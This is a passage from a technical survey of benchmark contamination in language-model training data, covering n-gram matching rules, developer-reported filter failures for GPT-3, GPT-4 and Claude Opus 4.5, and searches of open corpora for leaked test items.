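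Nguyen and colleagues also measure overlap as a fraction of the document, but they set the threshold very low. Their rule flags a document that shares at least three distinct 13-grams with the benchmark index, provided these make up at least 0.1% of the document's distinct 13-grams. A complete copy of the 60-token item would fall below 0.1% only in a document with more than 48,000 distinct 13-grams, so the percentage hardly matters except in book-length documents.

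*Phi-4 Technical Report* divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in the shorter text, whether that is the document or the test item. A long page containing the whole item therefore scores 100%, but so does a 30-token fragment containing only half of the question. Dividing by the number of n-grams in the test item would give the fragment a score of 44%.

Dividing by the number of n-grams in the item also has a weakness when the item includes a long passage. If a reading test item has a 500-token passage and a 20-token question, a page that reproduces only the question shares at most 8 of the item's 508 13-grams, or 1.6%, although the question is the part written for the test. A page that reproduces only the passage scores above 95%. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by scoring the input and the reference answer separately. They call an overlap "possible" if either part has any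 match, and "likely" only if at least 80% of the tokens in both parts match.

### Matches that are not copies

Loose settings create the opposite problem, because much of the text in a benchmark comes from other sources. Kim and colleagues searched samples of up to one million documents from each of their four corpora and counted any item that shared a 13-gram. Nine of the 12 benchmarks, all except BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU, had matches for under 0.3% of their items in every sample. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, had matches for 3.1% of its items in DCLM but 11.3% in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value.

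This is probably because FineWeb-Edu contains more encyclopedic text, which is where the BoolQ passages come from. A model that has read the passage has no unfair advantage, since the test supplies it anyway. Kim and colleagues say in their appendix that the matches for all three benchmarks are overlaps with passages rather than leaked answers. They are more careful in the main text, saying they cannot rule out an effect on SciQ and MMLU. That caution seems right, because a shared 13-gram shows only that 13 words in a row match. Someone would have to read the matches to know whether a question appeared next to them.

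Code produces many matches of this kind. In *MixtureVitae*, the filter flagged 341,554 documents for HumanEval, or about 2,000 for each problem, and another 303,558 for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's large body of public code, which naturally contains common programming exercises. When they dropped every MBPP problem with a match, 331 of 500 remained, and their model scored 38% on both the full and reduced sets. The matches probably gave it little help, though the test cannot rule out that some were real copies.

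Stock phrases also cause false matches in mathematics. Singh and colleagues found GSM8K problems that matched the training data only on scraps such as "a mosaic with chips of". These can be hard to tell from real contamination. Another GSM8K problem asks about assembling "57 cars and 73 motorcycles", and the closest training text had "84 cars and 73 motorcycles". The match covered about 11% of the problem. Only the two larger of the four Llama models they tested solved it, which fits the idea that the larger models had learned from a variant of the problem, but a single problem is very weak evidence.

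How much false positives matter depends on what the developer does with a match. If the developer deletes text, a false positive means losing some training data. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 cut out just the matching passage, which saves the rest of a long document but may leave in the answer or an edited part of the question. *FLUX* deleted the whole document, which removes these too.

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* warns that aggressive filtering can make a model generalise less well. For web text, the effect seems small. Kim and colleagues deleted every DCLM document that shared even one 13-gram with any of their 12 benchmarks, which removed 0.13% of 630 million documents, or roughly 800,000. They then trained new 1.34-billion-parameter models on selections from the remaining documents. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by no more than the usual variation between runs, and for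 the model trained on a random selection it rose slightly, from 58.3% to 58.8%. Developers of pretraining corpora could therefore delete documents on much weaker matches than most of them now require. Post-training sets are smaller and resemble the benchmarks more closely, so deleting on weak matches might do more harm there.

False positives do more damage if the developer flags test items and leaves the training data unchanged. They put uncontaminated items in the contaminated group, so comparing that group with the clean subset shows little difference even if the real copies raised scores a great deal. In an extreme case, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 8-gram overlap gave such high contamination scores on MMLU-Pro and some other benchmarks, even with stricter thresholds, that Meta could not estimate contamination's effect on performance.

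### What comparisons of settings have found

Singh and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of settings, using 13 benchmarks and seven models from the 2023 Llama 1 and Pythia families. They had no list of items known to be contaminated, so they judged each setting by the gap between a model's score on the whole benchmark and its score on the items that the setting classed as clean. If the flagged items gave the model an advantage, the clean score should be lower.

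They compared four ways of scoring overlap:

- the share of the item's n-grams that occur in the training data
- the share of its tokens that lie inside a matching n-gram
- the same share of tokens, but with each match extended in both directions and a few mismatched tokens allowed
- the share of its tokens that lie in the single longest match

These scores can differ widely for the same text. The 60-token copy with edits at tokens 20 and 40 shares 70% of the item's 8-grams. Matching 8-grams cover 97% of the item's tokens, but the longest single match covers only 33%.

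The longest match worked best overall. It was the only score that showed a significant effect on GSM8K, MBPP and MATH, probably because it ignores scattered phrases from unrelated documents. It did less well on HellaSwag and PIQA, two common-sense tests scored by comparing the probability the model assigns to each answer. On such tests, even a short shared phrase may raise the probability of the right answer. The researchers doubt whether such matches should count as contamination.

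Longer n-grams missed items on which contamination seemed to raise scores. On PIQA, 33.8% of items had at least one match with 10-grams and 67.9% with 8-grams, and the largest Llama model did better on the additional items than its clean score would suggest. The researchers saw the same pattern on almost every benchmark, so they recommend n = 8, the shortest length they tried. They also found that even a single occurrence in the training data was worth counting, because ignoring n-grams that occurred only a few times caused more misses.

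The best thresholds were far lower than the ones developers had been using. For the largest Llama model, they ranged from 5% to 24% of an item, depending on the benchmark, while Google had used 70% for PaLM and Meta had used 80% for some of its Llama 2 analysis. These percentages are not all calculated the same way. Some count only the longest match, which gives a lower figure than adding up all the matches. But the best thresholds for PIQA and HellaSwag, which did use totals, were still only 13% and 24%. Singh and colleagues conclude that earlier reports had often underestimated the effect of contamination because their settings flagged the wrong items.

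The ranking of items from least to most contaminated stayed nearly the same whether the method allowed no mismatched tokens or five. This is surprising, since a single edit can break several n-gram matches. The researchers suspect the setting had little effect because it allowed only substitutions, while real copies also gain and lose words. Another possible reason is that, with n-grams as short as eight tokens, a copy with a couple of substitutions already scores close to 100%.

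The researchers acknowledge limits to this way of judging settings. A rule that happened to flag easy items would look good, because models score higher on easy items whether or not they have seen them. The method would also underrate a rule that flagged real copies if the model was too weak to memorise them. The models are now old, and larger ones may benefit from fainter traces of test data. Meta used this method for Llama 3.1, and its trouble with MMLU-Pro shows that a short n-gram does not suit every test.

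Newer reports compare fewer settings. *QCBench* (2025), a benchmark of 350 quantitative chemistry problems, combines 8-gram matching with a fuzzy match that scores the overall similarity of two strings. Raising the fuzzy threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the number of suspect problems from 26 to 13. From 0.7 upward the fuzzy match added no suspects, so the remaining ones presumably came from the n-gram search. Kim and colleagues repeated their scan under the rules of several earlier teams, including Llama 2's 80% criterion, but published match rates only for a single shared 13-gram. Their scan is a good check on their own results, but it doesn't show how much the rules disagree.

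None of these three comparisons gives a miss rate directly, because the researchers didn't know beforehand where the copies were. An outsider who has rebuilt a developer's filter can measure its miss rate by changing one, two or four tokens in each benchmark item, inserting the items into pages of different lengths, and counting how many the filter misses.

An outsider should be wary of a clean second scan that uses the same rule as the first. After deleting the matching documents from DCLM, Kim and colleagues searched samples of the new training sets with the same 13-gram index and found no matches. This confirms that the deletion worked, but the second scan would miss any edited copy that the first one missed. Searching for those copies requires a looser rule than the filter used, such as one with shorter n-grams that measures overlap as a fraction of the test item.

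## Failures that developers reported themselves: GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5

A rebuilt filter shows what a rule would miss if the developer ran it as described. But programs sometimes fail, and developers sometimes describe their own training data wrongly. Outsiders can rarely detect either problem when the data is closed, so most known cases come from developers who checked their own work and published the results, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 and GPT-4 and Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.5. These reports don't mean that the three models were unusually contaminated. Most of the developers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had published no overlap analysis, so similar failures in their models may have gone unreported.

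### How GPT-3's filter worked

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a mixture of web pages, books and English Wikipedia. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe how they searched this text for any 13-gram that also occurred in the test or development set of a benchmark they planned to use. (A development set is a part of a benchmark reserved for adjusting a method before the final test.)

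Their program converted text to lower case, removed punctuation and used spaces to separate words. Wherever a training document shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, the program cut out those words and a 200-character window around them, which split the document. It discarded any piece shorter than 200 characters, and the whole document if it was split into more than 10 pieces.

An earlier version deleted every document with even one match, which Brown and colleagues found too harsh on long texts. If a test set included a Wikipedia article that quoted one line of a novel, the old rule would delete the whole novel, while the new one would remove a few sentences. The limit of 10 pieces was probably meant for pages that reproduce much of a test set, since each question scattered over a page would cause a cut.

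The program also ignored any 13-gram that occurred in more than 10 training documents. The researchers found that most of these phrases were common cultural expressions, legal boilerplate and similar text, which they wanted the model to learn. Like the list of common phrases in Phi-4's filter, this exemption can leave popular test items in the training data, and those are the items a model is most likely to memorise. OpenAI had already removed near-duplicate documents, so many copies of one page might count only once, but a question quoted on 11 otherwise different pages would still be exempt.

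### A bug in long documents

The filter failed on long documents such as books, which were the main reason OpenAI had switched from deleting whole documents to cutting passages out of them. According to the paper, a bug made the program remove only some of the overlaps it had detected. This suggests that the search worked and the cutting went wrong. Brown and colleagues don't explain the error further or give the document length at which it began.

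Two book collections supplied 16% of GPT-3's training text. The model trained on the smaller one, which had 12 billion tokens, about 1.9 times, so it trained on any test material in that collection about twice.

OpenAI discovered the bug through an overlap check meant mainly to measure contamination. If the team had run the same check on the filtered data before training, it could have fixed the bug and filtered again. By the time it found the bug, it judged retraining too expensive. Training the full model took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.

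OpenAI could have estimated the bug's effect by retraining a smaller model. It had also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, and the one with 6.7 billion parameters took 139 petaflop/s-days, less than 4% of the computing for the full model. Comparing that version with one retrained on correctly filtered data would have directly measured the bug's effect at that size, though it might have understated the effect on the full model, since larger models memorise more. The paper describes no such experiment and relies on the overlap check.

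### What the overlap check found

For the check, Brown and colleagues chose a separate n-gram length for each benchmark. They used the 5th percentile of item length in words, so that about 95% of items would be long enough to search for, but never more than 13 words and, except for some word puzzles, never fewer than 8. An item was flagged if any of its n-grams occurred in the training corpus. They then compared GPT-3's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the clean subset.

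The check flagged more than half of the items in nine of the 42 rows in their results table. The selection below adds what the researchers found when they read the matches. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for QuAC and DROP, which are scored by overlap with the reference answer, and the translation test, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation.

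| Benchmark | Items | Flagged | Score on all items | Score on flagged items | Score on clean items | What the matches contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,353 | 7,315 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 | Source passages without the questions |
| DROP | 9,536 | 8,898 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 | Source passages without the questions |
| Winograd | 273 | 164 | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 132 test items in another format |
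| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 2,209 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 | Apparently much genuine test material |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 526 | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 | Some web pages that the item writers had used |
| German to English (2016) | 2,999 | 739 | 43.0 | 47.4 | 40.8 | News snippets in one language, without translations |
| Anagrams 1 | 10,000 | 327 | 15.0 | 49.8 | 13.8 | Mostly trivial puzzles such as "kayak = kayak" |

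QuAC, a set of conversational questions and answers about a passage, had only 38 clean items, or 1% after rounding up. GPT-3 scored about 10 points higher on those than on the whole benchmark, but 38 items are too few for the difference to mean much. The check also flagged more than 90% of DROP and of SQuAD 2, another reading test. In every match the researchers inspected for these three benchmarks, the training data contained the passage but none of the questions or answers. As with the BoolQ passages, this gives the model no unfair advantage. The researchers attribute the lower clean score on DROP to the few clean items being of a different kind. This is plausible, but they offer no separate test of it.

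The PIQA result is harder to explain. PIQA tests whether a model can pick the sensible way to do an everyday physical task, and GPT-3 scored 10.6 points higher on the 526 flagged items than on the 1,312 clean ones. That gap is far too large to be chance. Copies of the test itself are very unlikely to be the cause, because PIQA's creators kept the answers hidden and released the test after OpenAI had collected the training data. But the training data included some of the web pages that the item writers had worked from, so GPT-3 may have memorized solutions from them.

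The other possibility is that items copied from web pages are easier. Brown and colleagues prefer this explanation because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop on the clean subset. This supports their explanation somewhat, but the smaller model still has about 7 billion parameters and can memorise a good deal. Brown and colleagues concede that they can't prove their explanation, and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

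LAMBADA shows the reverse pattern, with real contamination but hardly any effect. The model must guess the last word of each passage. The check flagged 43% of the passages, and many of the matches seem to have been genuine, yet GPT-3 scored only 0.9 points higher on flagged passages than on clean ones. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI presented each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which rules out the simplest kind of recitation. Contamination also can't account for GPT-3's lead on this test, since it scored 86.0 on the clean passages alone and the best earlier result was 68.0.

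A gap between scores on flagged and clean items can be misleading, as the anagram results show. GPT-3 solved about half of the flagged puzzles and 14% of the clean ones, but most of the matches were not solutions it could have memorised. The check had flagged puzzles in which the scrambled word and the answer were identical or nearly so.

The published figures for Winograd, a test of what a pronoun refers to, are inconsistent. In the text, Brown and colleagues say 45% of the items were flagged, which would be about 123 of 273, but their table lists 164, or 60%. They also write that 132 Winograd schemas really were in the training data. If each schema is one item, that is more than the 123 implied by the text, so the table is probably more accurate. The text may describe an earlier run of the analysis. In both versions, the score on the clean items was slightly lower than the overall score,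 and this result also carries an asterisk.

Comparing the score on clean items with the score on all items shows how far the published score may be inflated. It is a weaker test of whether the model memorised anything, because a small group of flagged items barely changes the average. On HellaSwag, GPT-3 scored 86.2 on the 152 flagged items and 79.2 on the other 9,890. The overall score was 79.3, almost the same as the clean score, so the researchers did not include HellaSwag in the groups of benchmarks they reviewed more closely.

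### Benchmarks left out of the paper

Brown and colleagues dropped the One Billion Word benchmark, the Children's Book Test, and four tests of how well a model predicts Wikipedia text. The last five were almost wholly contained in the training data, which left no usable clean subset. The researchers had intended to report results on them but used the Penn Treebank instead, a collection that predates most of the web.

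The omitted tests are the clearest evidence of the bug, and the paper's appendix links them to it directly. A working filter would have found long shared passages in the books and articles behind those tests and cut up or discarded the documents. The appendix refers readers to the table for these benchmarks' overlap, but the table leaves them out, so readers can't see how large the overlap was.

Leaving out the worst cases was the cautious choice, but it means the paper's conclusion covers only the benchmarks that remained. The researchers found that scores on most of these hardly changed on the clean subset. They concluded that either their check had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect.

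The researchers also expected small effects because GPT-3 predicted unseen text nearly as well as its own training text, which suggests that it had not memorised its training data in general. But this result is an average over hundreds of billions of tokens, so the model could have memorised a few thousand test items word for word, particularly items that occur on many pages, without noticeably changing it. The comparison of clean and flagged scores is better evidence. Its main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the clean items might be easier, which would hide an effect of memorisation. They consider this unlikely because so many benchmarks showed almost no change and the small models showed about the same changes as the large one.

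### Why the flagged items are not what the bug left behind

The check used a looser rule than the filter, so some of the text it flagged would have remained even if the filter had worked perfectly. The flagged share is therefore not a measurement of the bug's damage. The filter looked for 13 words in a row, while the check used 8 for PIQA, 9 for Winograd and 10 for the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. The filter also skipped phrases that occurred in more than 10 documents, but the check counted a match with any document.

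The check also covered data that GPT-3 was not trained on, because Brown and colleagues searched the full corpus but trained the model on only about 40% of the filtered Common Crawl documents. If an item's wording appeared in just one of those documents, there was about a 60% chance that the document was not used in training. If it appeared in three, the chance that none of them were used falls to about 22%.

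Many items in reading tests were flagged only because their source passages appeared in the training data. The filter may well have been meant to remove those passages, so some of them could technically be left over from the bug. But they contain no test questions, and counting them as residual contamination would make the problem look much worse than it was.

The check can also understate contamination. Like any n-gram search, it missed reworded items, and for most benchmarks it ignored items of fewer than 8 words. The flagged share is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on residual contamination. OpenAI did not publish how many overlaps the filter detected and how many of those it removed, which would have measured the bug directly.

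### GPT-4 and BIG-bench

OpenAI used a simpler check for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company removed spaces and symbols from the test items and the training data, then picked three 50-character stretches at random from each test item. It counted an item as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training data. The search used the question and its context but ignored the answer.

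Sampling makes the check fast but less reliable. If the training data contained a complete copy of a 300-character question with one character changed in the middle, the check would miss it less than 1% of the time, because all three sampled stretches would have to include that character. The check would miss a page that quotes only the first 100 characters about half the time, because each stretch has about a one in five chance of lying inside the quoted part.

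In its check, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake. BIG-bench has more than 200 tasks, written by hundreds of researchers to test language models. OpenAI left the benchmark out of GPT-4's published results, as it had with the Wikipedia tests for GPT-3, and gave few other details.

BIG-bench's creators had tried to prevent this mistake by putting a canary string in the task files, a unique marker that developers can search for to exclude every file containing it. The marker works only if copies of the file keep it and the developer filters on it. OpenAI does not explain in its report which of these conditions failed.

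### Claude Opus 4.5's three filters

Anthropic ran three filters over its training data for Claude Opus 4.5 and still found test items afterwards, according to the model's *System Card* (2025), a report on its abilities and safety. No program is known to have malfunctioned.

One filter looked for exact copies of test questions with their answers and deleted any document that contained at least five such pairs, so it would miss a page with four. Anthropic considers this filter effective for multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and GPQA, whose questions often appear online in long lists.

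For tests with longer texts, the company compared 20-grams and dropped documents that overlapped by more than 40% with any evaluation. It doesn't say whether it divided the overlap by the length of the document or of the evaluation, which can decide whether an exact copy stays in the data. It also doesn't say whether "evaluation" means one item or a whole benchmark. If a test has 30 problems of equal length, an exact copy of one problem contains only about 3% of the test's 20-grams, so a filter that divided by the length of the whole benchmark would keep the document.

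The remaining filter removed documents that contained a canary string, or whole collections of associated documents if one of them contained it. Anthropic searched for two such strings, one from BIG-bench and one from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, is among the benchmarks that carry a canary string.

After filtering, Anthropic searched the training data by hand for descriptions, questions and answers from the benchmarks it reports on, trying various fragments and rearrangements. Contamination was low for many of the benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. For AIME, an investigation found rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers that had stayed in the training data despite what Anthropic calls targeted efforts to remove them. The company says formatting differences can hide such documents from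 its filters.

This outcome is unsurprising because a typical web page discussing one AIME problem could pass all three filters even if each worked perfectly. Such a page has one question and answer, well short of five pairs. AIME problems are short, so the 20-gram filter may not have covered them, and rewording would break most 20-grams anyway. The exam papers also carry no canary string. Unlike GPT-3's failure, this one came from a gap in the rules, so running the program again on the same data would not have fixed it.

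Anthropic recommends that people who write evaluations attach canary strings to them, and that people who run evaluations attach the strings to the models' responses. This would help with the model-written answers, which often reach the web with published test results. It would do little about students who reword problems on forums, because they may not know about canary strings.

Anthropic also does not report how many documents it found, how many AIME problems they covered or which stage of training used them. The system card's summary table of results omits AIME, although the card has a separate section on AIME 2025.

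### The AIME transcript

The problem first drew attention because Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned incorrectly on some AIME questions and still gave the right answer. Anthropic prints one example and treats it as a sign of memorisation, but the example is weaker evidence than it looks.

In this problem, the solver must find the probability that a random subset of the positive divisors of 2025 is non-empty and has a least common multiple of 2025. The solver writes this probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and gives m + n as the answer.

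Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 5 × 3 = 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. The least common multiple is 2025 only if the subset includes at least one multiple of 3⁴ and at least one multiple of 5². Of the 15 divisors, 12 are not multiples of 3⁴, 10 are not multiples of 5², and 8 are multiples of neither. Subtracting the subsets that fail each condition, and adding back those that fail both, gives the number of successful subsets:

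2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904

Claude Opus 4.5 only factorised 2025 in the printed reasoning before its answer. In the answer itself, it went through the count above and arrived at 27,904. It swapped the conditions for the terms 2¹² and 2¹⁰, but this does not change the total.

It then mistakenly subtracted 1 for the empty set, which the calculation had already excluded, and got 27,903. It correctly noted that 27,903 and 32,768 have no common factor, but wrote that their sum was 237 instead of 60,671. The correct answer to the problem is 237.

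Anthropic points out that the model produced this number without having reasoned toward it. But the model had come very close, because the earlier count gives the fraction 27,904/32,768. Dividing both numbers by 256 gives 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237. The model may have done this reduction internally without writing it down. It could also have ruled out the sum 60,671, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

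Memorisation is still a good explanation, perhaps the better one, since nothing in the transcript acknowledges the model's error. But a single transcript can't rule out that the model did the arithmetic without writing it down. The search of the training data is much stronger evidence of contamination, because it found the rephrased problems and solutions and doesn't depend on how the model reached 237. The transcript was useful mainly as a reason to search the data. Someone without access to the data would have had only the suspicious answer as evidence.

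### A correction about ARC-AGI-1

Anthropic also corrected a claim in the same card about ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. In the first version of the card, Anthropic said it had trained only on the benchmark's public training puzzles. In a correction dated November 24, 2025, in the card's list of changes, the company explained that it had instead combined the public training and test puzzles, reshuffled them and trained on a new split of the mixture.

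The first version of the card also had a chart of scores on the public test set, which was the source of some of those training puzzles. The corrected chart uses scores that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured on a set of unpublished puzzles. Anthropic did not train on that set. Anthropic also says that all its reported numbers came from the unpublished set, but it admits that the old chart's scores did not, so the statement can be true only of the corrected card.

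No decontamination filter would have prevented this error, because the developers put the puzzles into the training data on purpose. The mistake was in the description. Training on public puzzles is defensible if the final test uses different ones, but readers of the first version would have thought the chart showed a test on unseen material. The error fits Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that some companies keep imprecise records of their training data. The company corrected the card with little effort, but an outsider could not have known it was wrong.

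### What Anthropic disclosed later

Anthropic has issued several more system cards since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, appeared on September 1, 2026. Its contents page lists no section on decontamination. The introduction mentions deduplication and classification among the methods for cleaning the training data, and the chapter on capabilities deals with contamination one benchmark at a time. (The model has since had a successor, which the company presented in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

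Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.1 may have trained on some of the abstracts used to create ArXivMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and says it has not checked. The test's organisers draw new problems each month from the abstracts of recent papers, and the model's training data runs to June 2026. On the 49 problems from that month, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 86.7%.

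An abstract that announces a result may well contain the answer to the problem based on it, so an overlap with the training data could be serious. The lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is a little over two problems, which could be explained by the model having seen a few of the abstracts in training. Checking would have meant searching for only 49 short texts. Writing new problems protects a benchmark only while the problems are newer than the training data, and the developer's own dates left it unclear whether these were.

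A separate problem is that a model with web access can look up answers during the test. Anthropic says that when it tested Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked dozens of sites, including the dataset host Hugging Face, GitHub's search page and several web archives. Another model, Claude Opus 5, read the transcripts for signs that Fable 5.1 had found answers in sources about the exam, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools and 60.9% without.

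These precautions make the score with tools more credible, but they don't affect what the model learned in training. The training data may already include a blocked website. For Opus 4.5, the company had reported that a manual search of the training data found little contamination from this exam. The Fable 5.1 card includes no such result in its account of the exam.

Several other benchmarks in the chapter are designed to make contamination less likely. DeepSWE consists of 113 programming tasks written from scratch for this reason. The ARC Prize Foundation again measured the ARC-AGI scores on puzzles it had not published, and Zapier, a company that makes automation software, keeps a private set of tasks for its AutomationBench leaderboard. Scores on such tests depend less on the developer's filter, which helps readers who can't inspect it. However, they also give readers less information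 about the filter, and so about the older public benchmarks that developers still report.

ProgramBench shows a limit of that approach. In this test, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic reports a score of 87.6% for Fable 5.1 on 166 of the 200 tasks. The rules forbid internet access and decompilation, but the tasks include SQLite, FFmpeg and other open-source programs whose code is public, and the model has very probably trained on some of it. A developer could remove that overlap only by deleting the code of some of the most widely used software from the training data.

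## Searching open training data for word-for-word survivors

When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can check the filter directly by searching the data for each test item. Reading through 46 terabytes of text for every item would take far too long, so researchers first build an index, a file that lets a program find any phrase without reading all the text.

### An index for 46 terabytes

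The standard index for exact phrases is a suffix array. It lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other. A program can then find them the way a person finds a word in a dictionary. But suffix arrays are large. The original Infini-gram, which used one, needed about six times as much space as its 12 terabytes of text.

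For Infini-gram mini, Xu and colleagues instead used an FM-index, a compressed structure that biologists use to search genomes. For each position in the sorted list, it stores the character just before that position in the text, but it keeps only a sample of the positions themselves.

The researchers illustrate the search with the word "banana". Sorted alphabetically, the strings that start at its six positions are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". To count how often "ana" occurs, the program works backwards from its last letter, using only the stored letters. Three of the strings start with "a", and the letter "n" comes before two of them, so "na" occurs twice. The letter before each "na" is "a", so "ana" also occurs twice.

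The index can also rebuild the original text from those letters, so it doesn't need a separate copy. It takes up 44% as much space as the text. Building it took 50 days on one large server, and would have taken about 19 hours on 75 servers.

Counting how often a 50-character phrase appears in DCLM-baseline, the largest of the indexed corpora at 17 terabytes, takes about 1.7 seconds. The researchers put the index online, so outsiders can search these corpora without building their own.

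The index finds only exact matches, including capitalization, and can't efficiently search for two phrases in the same document. An outsider therefore has to retrieve the matching text and read it to check whether a question appears with its answer.

### What the search counts as a copy

Xu and colleagues score each test item by the share of its 50-character stretches that occur in the corpus. They class items at 80% or more as dirty, items below 20% as clean, and anything in between as suspicious. The thresholds come from Meta's report on Llama 2.

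This definition of a copy is strict for short questions. An imaginary 50-word question has 42 such stretches. Changing one word in the middle breaks nine of them and leaves 79% intact, so the question just misses the dirty category. The rule is loose in another way, because the program looks up each stretch separately. An item could count as dirty even if its parts came from several unrelated documents, though this is unlikely for a question with distinctive wording.

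For most benchmarks, the researchers searched only for the question, since an answer such as "B" or "12" would match too much unrelated text. For reading tests, they searched for the passage.

### Results for 24 benchmarks

The table gives the percentage of dirty items for the 14 benchmarks that reached 2% in at least one corpus. The Pile dates from 2020, DCLM-baseline draws on web crawls up to 2022, and the last two columns cover unfiltered crawls from early 2025. The researchers used a sample of 1,000 items for the larger benchmarks.

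| Benchmark | Items searched | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1,000 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| GPQA | 448 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,000 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
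| MGSM (GSM8K in other languages) | 250 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,000 | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 1,000 | 1.5 | 32.3 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| CoQA (reading) | 500 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 1,000 | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |

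The other ten benchmarks never exceeded 1.4%. The search found no dirty items for Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and at most one each for HumanEval, HumanEval+ and SWE-bench.

More than a quarter of the MMLU questions and almost a third of the ARC questions were found in one widely used corpus. These figures are stronger evidence of contamination than the 40% for SQuAD, which Xu and colleagues give as their most striking result, because the SQuAD figure counts background passages rather than questions.

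The researchers also conclude that newer benchmarks are gradually getting into recent web data. That is probably true, but results from a single crawl can be very misleading. Between the two 2025 crawls, GSM8K's rate fell from 5.5% to 0.8%, while SQuAD's rose from 2.7% to 33.0%. Such swings suggest that a few pages can account for most of a benchmark's rate. For GSM8K, the main source in the first crawl was a Hugging Face dataset of its problems with deliberate mistakes added to the solutions. AIME's 10% rate also represents only three problems.

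A benchmark with a low dirty rate can still have a lot of partial overlap with the training data. HellaSwag had no dirty items in DCLM-baseline but 341 suspicious ones out of 1,000, and LiveCodeBench had 188 suspicious items out of 880 in the first 2025 crawl. Some of these may be lightly edited copies, and others may share only stock phrases. The researchers did not sort them, so the number of copies is unknown.

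GPT-4o mini classified each dirty item using the benchmark's version and about 850 characters of the matching document. By its classification, the correct answer appeared in the benchmark's own form for 72.5% of the dirty items in the Pile, 82.6% in DCLM-baseline and 58% in the first 2025 crawl. It labeled 1% to 3% as false matches.

The shares with answers may be somewhat too high. In a reading test such as SQuAD, the answer is normally a phrase from the passage, so any copy of the passage contains it. Reading passages made up more than a quarter of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline.

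The matching documents came from ordinary sources. A blogger had quoted a GPQA question, with permission, to show how hard the test was. A website that records changes to software projects contained a SWE-bench task, and the edit history of a Hugging Face page contained an example from BigBenchHard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks.

### Which corpora test a claim

The rates Xu and colleagues report show how much test material a developer would have to remove before training on this text. None of these figures shows that a decontamination filter failed, because Common Crawl doesn't promise to leave out benchmarks, and Xu and colleagues cite no such promise from the developers of the Pile or DCLM-baseline.

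The best-known earlier searches also could not show whether a particular filter worked, because they only surveyed what public corpora contained. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found over half of QNLI's background sentences in C4, whose developers had filtered it for language and quality but not for benchmarks. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar et al., 2024) indexed 35 terabytes of public corpora and found test items from the Winograd Schema Challenge and from parts of GLUE and SuperGLUE. Both studies gave developers good reason to filter for benchmarks.

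Smaller datasets for post-training can be at least as contaminated. *II Thought RL v0*, a post introducing a dataset for reinforcement learning, reports that two public collections of mathematics problems overlap with MATH-500. OpenR1 contained nearly 20 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and DeepScaler contained at least 100. Developers often reuse such collections, so they need to filter at this stage too.

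To test a removal claim, an outsider needs the developer's statement that it removed a benchmark and access to the data that remained. Removal counts for each source can help the outsider decide where to search first. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, lists how many examples the developers' filter removed from each fine-tuning dataset. The filter removed 60,367 of the 346,751 examples (17.4%) in one multilingual dataset, but none from eight others, including sets in Romansh, Swiss German and African languages.

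An outsider should still search the datasets with no removals, because a filter built from English test items would miss translated ones.

### What the Olmo 3 team said it had removed

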